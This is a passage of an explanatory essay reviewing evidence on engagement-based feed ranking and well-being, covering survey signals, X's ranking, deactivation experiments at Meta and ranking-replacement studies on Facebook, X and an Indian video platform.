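A live test is better evidence that the answers are useful for ranking. Meta trained a model to predict the answers, boosted videos with more than a 76% predicted chance of a positive one, and demoted those with less than a 38% chance. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%), "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, and reported content fell by 1.36%. The gain in sessions is tiny, but Instagram has approved ranking changes for gains of about the same size.

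Answers about interest hardly helped to predict retention here, but this is compatible with Meta's other work, in which ranking by predicted interest improved retention on Reels. One answer about one video reveals little about whether someone will return, while a change in ranking affects every video they see.

Bakhshi and colleagues present their question as a more user-centered way to rank, but they judged it by how well it predicts return. By that standard, "worth your time" is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that people return to feeds that are barely worth their time as well as to good ones. Asking whether the time was well spent might distinguish these feeds, but asking about returning can't. The main reason to ask people anything is that what they value can differ from what brings them back, and a platform that keeps only the questions that predict return loses much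 of that information.

Meta's own data show some sign of the difference. For videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, people's intention to return correlated more closely with whether the video was worth their time (0.69) than with whether it matched their interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it was the other way around (0.51 and 0.65). The researchers acknowledge that their results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects".

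### What other platforms have found

Platforms keep most of what they know about surveys private, but some of it came out at a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, including staff from seven large platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines the workshop discussion with public evidence and leaked Facebook documents. Five of the seven platforms already used predicted survey answers. One said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers.

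Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Participants said it was hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was a low bar. This could be one reason "worth your time" predicted so little in Meta's study. YouTube once tried to get around the problem with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

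Platforms also choose survey questions for the results they produce. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Facebook could then demote misleading posts on the grounds that users disliked them. That was probably a good use of a survey, but Meta has also looked for a question that predicts whether users will return, which shows how the same method can serve the company's own goals.

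Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can be an objective: company goals, team goals over six to twelve months, criteria for launching a change, and terms in the ranking formula. Survey answers mostly enter through the ranking formula. Decisions at the other levels usually depend on metrics such as daily users, revenue and the prevalence of content that breaks the rules. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, said in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that engagement terms still dominate the formula too. So surveys have changed what platforms show people without replacing engagement as the objective.

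Platforms have commercial reasons to use surveys anyway. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and Renmin University, point out that questionnaires record dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, whereas likes record only satisfaction. *USM* (2024), another study of surveys shown in a feed, argues that inappropriate content can harm users' psychological well-being and drive them away. A platform can address both problems as long as they occur together.

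However, short tests may miss the commercial benefit, as they did when YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. Facebook once removed many of its quality measures, such as its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

Showing that ranking changes improve people's lives is much harder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook promoted its "meaningful social interactions" ranking as good for well-being, but when it surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, it found no difference in general well-being between those with the ranking and those who had gone without the recent changes for six months. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced negative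 social comparison by 2% but also had no detectable effect on well-being.

These averages can hide larger effects on a few people, since an average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. The experiments also leave out how publishers adapt to a new ranking. Even so, the results explain why platforms ask users about single videos. The answers differ from video to video, which a ranking system needs, while life satisfaction hardly responds to any one change in the feed. Narrower aims are more realistic. For example, one platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

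### "Unregretted user-seconds"

In 2023, after buying Twitter (now X), Elon Musk said he wanted to optimize for "unregretted true human user minutes", according to Gizmodo. Social Media Today quoted his January 2025 post saying that X's goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". He added that the platform was pushing too much negativity, which increased total time spent but not unregretted time.

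Counting only the seconds users don't regret would be better than counting all viewing time, but Kleinberg and colleagues' model makes two weaknesses clear. First, the measure ignores regretted seconds when it should subtract them. A visit with five items the user wanted scores the same as a visit with those five and two more that the user regrets. Second, the measure rewards padding, since people may not regret any single episode of a padded series.

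It is also unclear whether or how X measures regret. In its description of the code it released in May 2026, X says that a post's final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The published weight closest to a measure of regret is the penalty for posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested", mute or report. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outsider's reading of the public code, found that the "not interested" penalty rose from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in December, while a like rose from 0.5 points to 0.708. Relative to a like, the penalty therefore fell, from about 86 likes to 79. Mick also found that X had built, but not switched on, a 70% cut labeled "negativity" for some widely reposted posts from strangers.

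X has been more specific about the "user-seconds" part. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was improving its predictions of how long people view posts and whether they read them to the end. According to Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that average time on X in the United States had risen almost 40% since around July. The firm's analyst couldn't fully explain the rise and didn't rule out a fault in the data.

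Public evidence about regret is much thinner. In a 2023 poll on Musk's page, about half of the voters said their feed had improved over the past six months, and more than a third said it had got worse. The voters were self-selected, and the percentages Gizmodo reported add up to 104.

### Telling the feed what to show

Most platforms let people say what they want without a survey, through controls such as "see less like this", but Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few percent of users do so.

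The rest may still be unhappy with their feeds. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported in September 2026 that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Yet in research from 2022, only 1% to 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Defaults probably account for much of the gap. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The heaviest social media users, however, prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%, and they produce a disproportionate share of the behavior that platforms learn from.

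People use simpler controls more. Facebook put a small X in the corner of each post and used the clicks to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

Language models allow much more specific requests. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) built CTRL-Rec, a system that lets people ask in ordinary words for what they want, such as respectful posts from a different perspective. This might reduce the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found, at least for users who want to hear from the other side.

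A language model can judge whether an item fits a request, but it would be far too slow to judge billions of items every time somebody typed one. The researchers therefore had a language model score movies against simulated requests, and used 220,000 of these examples to train a faster system to imitate it. The faster system turns a request into a list of numbers and compares it with lists it has already computed for every item. The result enters the usual formula as one more term:

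score = engagement score + weight of request × predicted fit with request

In the earlier example, Ben's feed ranked a bicycle video (1.58) above a friend's baby photo (0.88). Suppose he asks for more news from friends and fewer repair videos, and the system gives the photo a fit of 0.9 and the video a fit of 0.1. If the request has a weight of 0.5, the video still ranks first, by 1.63 to 1.33. At a weight of 1, the photo ranks first, by 1.78 to 1.68.

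In a trial with 19 users of Letterboxd, a movie-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied making requests than using ordinary filters, and their engagement did not fall. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest drop in engagement. People also choose films more deliberately than they scroll, so requests might matter less to someone half an hour into a feed.

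Carroll and colleagues note that platforms could let users decide how much weight a request gets. That would be a bigger change than the plain-language interface. Ben could then give his request enough weight to override the predictions about his behavior, even if he visited less often as a result.

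## Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Changing how a feed ranks posts usually affects people's overall well-being too little to measure. Economists have therefore tested a much bigger change, which is leaving the app entirely. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks, then compare their mood with that of users who kept theirs. Because the users are chosen at random, a difference between the groups is probably an effect of leaving rather than a sign that unhappy people use social media more.

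### A month without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment, run in the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The researchers asked Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to stay off the site for four weeks. A computer then made a random offer. People who had named a price at or below the offer received the full offer and had to stay off Facebook, while the others got nothing and kept their accounts. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, since asking too much could lose them a deal they wanted and asking too little could leave them underpaid. The median price was about $100 and the mean was about $180.

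People who left gained about an hour a day. They said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Compared with people who stayed, they knew less about the news, held less polarized political views, and reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher.

When people could go back to Facebook after the month away, they used it over a fifth less, and about 80% said the break had been good for them. They also asked for up to 14% less money to leave for another four weeks. Economists often treat the price people demand as the value of a free service to its users, but the drop suggests that some of the original price probably reflected habit, or a poor guess about how much they would miss Facebook. Even after the drop, a typical user still wanted a good deal of money to leave.

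### Six weeks before the 2020 election

Two of the same economists then worked with Meta on an experiment about 20 times larger. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all U.S. adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The same main estimates appeared in an economics journal this November (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026).

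In each experiment, the researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the app for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups deactivated, the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

Some people in the group paid to stay away logged back in. On a given day during those five weeks, 15–20% of that group used the app, compared with about 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference in mood between the groups to estimate the effect of not using the app at all. For Facebook, the longer offer reduced use by about 87%, so their estimate of 0.060 SD corresponds to a difference of about 0.052 SD between the groups as assigned.

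Before and after, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The index of emotional state averages the three answers.

| Improvement from deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
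| **Index of all three** | **0.060 SD** | **0.041 SD** |
| p-value for the index | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| After correction for multiple tests | 0.002 | 0.139 |

The Instagram result passes an ordinary significance test but fails the stricter one that the researchers had chosen in advance. Its p-value of 0.016 means that if deactivation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 1.6% of the time. The study had 61 main outcomes, most of them political, so even if deactivation affected none of them, we would still expect about one to have a p-value that low. The stricter test corrects for this, and the corrected value for Instagram is above the 0.05 threshold.

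Allcott and colleagues report both the corrected and uncorrected figures because someone who cared only about mood from the start could reasonably use the uncorrected one. The Instagram effect is probably real, since the Facebook effect is in the same direction, but the evidence for Instagram is clearly weaker.

The effects also varied between groups. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for young men and for older users were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger adults. The researchers had not planned these comparisons or corrected them for multiple tests, and the four Instagram groups did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.062). The result for young women still deserves some weight because it matches a worry people had voiced long before the experiment.

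Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited ended up in the study. It excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, which probably ruled out many of the most attached users. Participants also knew they were in an experiment about leaving social media. The group that stayed away longer earned $125 more, which might have slightly improved their mood.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that read the study as showing little evidence of harm, noted that eight of the 27 co-authors were Meta researchers. Meta did not pay the academic co-authors, who had the final say over the analysis and text, and it could not block publication.

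### How large an effect of 0.06 is

Allcott and colleagues give several comparisons, all in standard deviations of similar measures of mood or well-being:

| Comparison | Size |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 |
| Having a college degree | 0.09 |
| Earning $50,000–100,000 instead of less than $50,000 | 0.16 |
| Average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioral therapy or mindfulness | 0.27 |
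| Decline among Americans aged 18–24 from 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 |
| Being a Republican instead of a Democrat | 0.48 |

Leaving Facebook would move the median user up about two percentiles in mood. The average effect across both apps and all three questions would be too small to notice in a friend. It is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

Still, leaving Facebook produced 22% of the benefit of an average psychological intervention, and leaving Instagram produced 15%. The control group's mood worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election, and staying off either app prevented more than half of that drop.

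For people aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram had an effect about 17% as large as the decline among young people. This does not mean that Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because five weeks off the app is very different from a whole generation adopting it over 15 years.

### Where the freed time went

In Anwar and colleagues' model, removing a feed helps people only if they do something better instead. Allcott and colleagues could check this for the roughly one-quarter of participants who let software track their phones.

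People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer on phone apps in total, so about three quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes on it, and their total app use did not change measurably. The time went in small amounts to Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps.

Participants who left Instagram kept using their phones, so the experiment mostly compares Instagram with other apps, several of which also rank posts by predicted engagement. A small effect could mean that such feeds do little harm, or that they all do about the same amount of harm. Any benefit from leaving Instagram probably came from something specific to Instagram, such as what people see there, rather than from using their phones less.

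This differs from the 2018 experiment, in which people reported spending more time offline. They may have misjudged their own phone use, as people often do. There was also less to do offline during the pandemic in fall 2020, so the later study may understate what people would gain by leaving in a normal year.

### Project Mercury

Meta had been running its own deactivation study, which it never published. The details come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. As advocates, the lawyers quote internal documents selectively.

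According to the brief, Meta designed the study, called Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in late 2019. Meta planned to ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to combine surveys with usage logs. Staff thought the design was much better than existing outside research. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

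Meta then halted the project, saying that media coverage of the company had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked whether that could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had kept quiet about cigarettes.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed. He said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025).

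Meta's scientific objection was reasonable. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better without it even if they don't. But every deactivation study has this problem, including the one Meta helped run that same fall, and it is a better reason to improve the design than to abandon it. The larger study reduced the problem by having the control group deactivate too, but could not rule it out.

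The larger study also found an improvement, so the effect in the pilot was probably in the right direction. The brief does not give the size of that effect or the number of participants, so the pilot adds little evidence about how large Facebook's effect is. It is more useful as evidence of how Meta treated unwelcome findings. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, other unredacted documents show that Meta set a goal of turning academics against Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who links social media to the decline in young people's mental health.

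### Other breaks and daily caps

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomized trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average improvement, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD. Results ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140. Small trials produce scattered results, and researchers are more likely to publish the striking ones, so the true average is probably lower than 0.11 SD.

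Christopher Ferguson is a psychologist and a longtime critic of claims that media harm young people. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), he writes that three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, have found null or weak effects. His own meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect of about 0.09 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

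That estimate is larger than the 0.060 SD effect that Allcott and colleagues could distinguish from zero with their much bigger sample, so much of the dispute is about whether to call an effect this small "nothing". Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch have objected that pooled averages mix breaks of a day, when people may feel something like withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks. This is a fair criticism of the averages, but five extra weeks without Facebook did not produce a large benefit either.

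Trials that ask people to cut down, without paying them to quit, have given weaker results. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults. Researchers told some participants to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day, but the mental health of those participants did not improve. The vast majority exceeded their limits. According to Ferguson, the experiments were meant to replicate an influential trial that had found small benefits and, unlike that trial, were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis in advance.

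These experiments are good evidence that telling young adults to use their phones less does little to help them, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they actually did so. With 870 people in two equal groups, the margin of error would be about ±0.13 SD before statistical adjustments, or twice the effect of leaving Facebook. An experiment would need roughly 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, even if everyone complied.

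Studies tend to find more encouraging results when their participants were already struggling or their designs were weaker. In *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress*, Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 220 distressed students either to limit social media to an hour a day or to use it without a limit. After three weeks, the students with the limit felt better about their weight and appearance than those without one.

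Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) covers a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of heavy users with symptoms of depression or anxiety. The headline presents reduced use as the cause of the improvement, but *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) describes an association. People may also go out more and scroll less because their depression has lifted.

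Direct Message News' *Cutting social media for one week dropped depressive symptoms 24.8 percent* (2026) reports the most dramatic figure, from a study of 373 young adults. The study had no randomized control group. People often join such studies when they feel bad and would feel better a week later even without a break, so the figure could greatly overstate the break's effect.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

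In all these trials, people leave while their friends stay. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied what happened when Facebook reached whole groups of friends together. Facebook opened to American colleges in batches from 2004, when a long-running national survey was already asking students about their mental health.

The method compares changes over time between colleges. Suppose the share of students reporting depression rose from 25% to 29% at a college that got Facebook between two surveys, and from 25% to 27% at a college that did not. The 2-point rise at the second college estimates what would have happened at the first without Facebook, so the remaining 2 points are attributed to Facebook. This works only if the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption is open to question because Facebook reached Harvard and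 other selective colleges first, though the staggered rollout lets the researchers test parts of it.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD. More students also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The researchers think the main cause was unfavorable comparison with other students.

The effect in the college study is about 40% larger than that of leaving Facebook in 2020. This might suggest that it matters whether a whole community uses the app, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell. The college study covered young students on a far smaller service. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that early Facebook had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing. If the estimate is right, Facebook could make students feel worse even before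 it ranked posts.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People demand a lot of money to leave an app, which is odd if they feel slightly better without it. This may be partly because leaving alone is worse than everybody leaving. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with college students who used TikTok and Instagram.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for everybody to deactivate, themselves included. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they found that the average TikTok user wanted $59 to deactivate alone but would have paid $28 for everybody to deactivate. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

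These answers are consistent. If a month in which nobody has the app counts as zero, they imply the following values:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including this student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everybody uses it except this student | −$87 | −$57 |

The student keeps using TikTok because −$28 is better than −$87, a difference of $59. The usual way of valuing free services measures only that difference, so it values TikTok at $59 a month for somebody who would pay to be rid of it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, and estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were in it. Students without accounts would have paid even more for others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

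Revealed preference fails here for a different reason than in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which relies on users having an impulsive self. The students in the trap may choose deliberately to stay, because they would otherwise miss jokes, plans and gossip. Return visits are supposed to show that users value a service more than the alternative, but here the service has made the alternative worse. A platform that ranks posts to increase visits could therefore gain by making people feel left out when they are away.

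The amounts are less certain than the pattern. Few people have experienced a month in which a whole campus quit TikTok, so students had to imagine it. They may have imagined that everyone would talk to each other more, when many would have moved to another video app. Some answers could also have been influenced by the fact that disapproving of TikTok is respectable, though real payments make this less likely.

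### Small averages, heavy users and the young

People who doubt that social media is harmful can cite nearly all of this evidence. The best experiment moved the typical user by two percentiles, and many trials found no effect. Ferguson argues that time on social media has almost no value for predicting young people's mental health once researchers account for factors such as personality, family and school.

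One reply is that small effects add up across many people. An effect equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes" would mean 38,000 people per million users. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to any small benefits of social media that a mood survey doesn't cover, such as learning about local events or keeping in touch with a cousin abroad.

Another reply is that a minority is affected much more badly than the average. The plaintiffs' brief cites a 2019 Meta survey of 42,000 people in which 12.5% had "problematic use", meaning they had trouble controlling their use and it harmed their sleep, relationships, parenting or work. If all the benefit of leaving Facebook went to a group of that size, an average benefit of 0.060 SD across everyone would be an average of 0.48 SD within the group, which is more than most therapy achieves.

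The experiments give this idea only mixed support. In the 2018 experiment, people who started with worse mood gained more from leaving Facebook, but the much larger 2020 experiment found no significant difference by initial mood or time spent on the app. It compared the top half of users with the bottom half, so it could easily have missed a large effect on the top few percent.

The evidence is weakest for adolescents, the focus of the public argument. The 2020 experiment excluded anyone under 18, and most of the other trials recruited students or other adults. *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) describes a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) goes further, citing two large studies of children to argue that the panic over social media is unfounded.

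Those two studies tracked children without assigning them to use more or less social media. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard observational methods to their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a problem for both Techdirt's argument and the many correlational studies that people cite against social media.

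Meta's internal surveys have a similar weakness. In one survey of about 2,500 teenagers, quoted in the plaintiffs' brief, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. They may well be right, but people often misjudge what causes their moods.

For adults, a few weeks away from Facebook or Instagram probably improves mood by between 0.04 and 0.1 SD on average. Young women on Instagram may gain more. Growing up among friends who all use these apps could affect a 13-year-old much more than this or hardly at all, and no trial in which individuals leave for a month can determine which. Australia's ban for under-16s affects whole friendship groups, so it might provide better evidence if enough teenagers stay off the apps.

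### The whole app and its ranking

These studies measure the effect of leaving the whole app, not the effect of engagement ranking. Someone who deactivates Instagram gives up the ranked feed, but also friends' photos, notifications, ads, like counts and the habit of checking. Any of these could account for the change in mood. Ranking could even make the app better for its users while something else makes it worse, and a deactivation study would measure only the small net effect. This is a practical concern because, in the college study, Facebook apparently harmed students when it had no feed to rank. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to leave people on the app and change only the order of the posts.

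## Experiments that replaced the ranking algorithm

While the 2020 deactivation study kept some people off Facebook and Instagram, Meta and many of the same academics changed only how other users' feeds ordered posts. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known of these experiments, which gave people a chronological feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

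### A chronological feed for three months

The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, so it covered the presidential election and the dispute over its result. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both apps than the control group, which kept the usual ranking. They also liked, commented and shared less. Some of that time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that time on TikTok rose 36%, or about 2.2 hours over the whole study, and time on YouTube rose 20%, or about 5.6 hours.

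On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half compared with the ranked feed, but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw. Posts from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose.

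None of this detectably changed people's politics. Both groups had about the same level of affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Their views on issues, knowledge of the news and participation in the election were also about the same.

Two related experiments kept the ranked feed but removed some content from it. One removed all reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for much of the misinformation on the site. According to Iyer's figures, people then spent about 5% less time on Facebook and saw less political news, but their polarization did not change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes the other experiment, in which Facebook showed 23,377 users about a third less content from like-minded sources. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes,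 including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

### Facebook's emergency measures

The ranked feed in these comparisons differed somewhat from Facebook's normal one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the study to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. They had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and many readers took this result as a fact about Facebook's ranking in general.

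Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after Election Day. That figure allows a rough correction for the emergency measures. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set to 100, the ranked feed's was 59. Without the measures, the ranked feed's share would have been about 78 if they were active for the whole study, or about 68 if they began on Election Day. It would still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but by 22% to 32% instead of 41%. This correction treats two different definitions of "untrustworthy" as equivalent, and a surge of false claims after the election could mean that the measures reduced the share by more than 24%.

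The correction matters less for the results on attitudes. Facebook's normal ranking might polarize people more than the version in the study did, but people's attitudes also did not change when Facebook cut uncivil content by half or like-minded content by a third.

A bigger worry is that Meta could change the control group's feed without telling anyone outside the company. Bagchi and colleagues show that a platform could do this to look better, not that Meta did. Michael Wagner, the academic appointed by the project to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence.

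### Turning X's algorithm on

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment there without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as off.

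| Effect, in SD | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked one called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Turning ranking off did not produce the opposite shift.

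Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. X's ranked feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 22%) and fewer from news organizations (11% against 27%). People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. The researchers found that if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it.

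Turning ranking off doesn't give people the feed they would have had if ranking had never been on. Participants in the Facebook study had already spent years adding friends and pages under a ranked feed, which may be why the chronological feed had no effect on their attitudes.

The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. They had chosen that setting, and whatever led them to choose it, such as a wish for more control, could also have affected how they reacted. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics did not change the results. The shift toward conservative views came mainly from Republicans and independents, and may be specific to X in 2023.

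### Random posts for two million people

A chronological feed still consists mostly of posts from accounts the user follows. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a feed that didn't depend on followed accounts, on an Indian video platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Kalra calls the platform TipTop to protect its identity. For a month, the platform showed randomly picked posts to 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept their personalized feeds.

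Kalra was mainly interested in toxic posts, meaning political posts that software rated as abusive, especially toward India's Muslim minority. The effect depended on how many of these a user had been seeing before:

| Earlier exposure to toxic posts | Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalized feed | Toxic posts viewed in a month, random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 13 |
| Average user | 19 | 14 |
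| Highest | 38 | 19 |

Personalization had directed toxic posts toward people who engaged with them and away from people who didn't. With the random feed, people who didn't engage with toxic posts saw slightly more abuse.

It also reduced time on the platform by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%. Views of toxic posts fell by 27%, partly because people viewed fewer posts overall. As a share of the posts people saw, toxic posts fell by only about 15%. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026), which later summarized the study, attributes the drop in toxic views mainly to people with a strong interest in toxic content, who used the platform less. In a survey, they reported spending more time on other apps.

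People on the random feed were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they did see one, and their political attitudes ended up the same as everyone else's. Kalra concludes that users' tastes are largely fixed and that the algorithm mostly serves those tastes. The results from a month of random posts are good evidence that tastes don't fade quickly, but weaker evidence about where they came from, because years of personalized posts could already have formed them, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulations.

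### Demoting hostile posts

Replacing a whole ranking system changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the ranking of only one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their ranked feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them, which made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

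After three days of normal use, the extension ran for a week, moving flagged posts down for some people, adding more of them for others, and leaving the control groups' feeds unchanged. People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings toward the other party have cooled by about this much in three years.

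Moving hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%, while adding them increased exposure by only 23%, yet the two effects were about the same size. This is more likely because the estimates are imprecise than because each additional hostile post matters less. If each additional post mattered less, removing nearly all of them should have had a much larger effect than adding a few. The margins of error run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the increase.

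When the extension asked people how they felt as they scrolled, those shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. In the survey at the end, neither rating differed significantly from the control group's. Posts can annoy people briefly without affecting their well-being over a longer period, which may explain why people in the Twitter audit felt angrier about tweets from the ranked feed, while Gauthier and colleagues found that turning ranking on or off had no effect on well-being.

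Demoting hostile posts did not significantly change how often people visited X, how long they stayed or what they liked. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, as long as it keeps showing political posts.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

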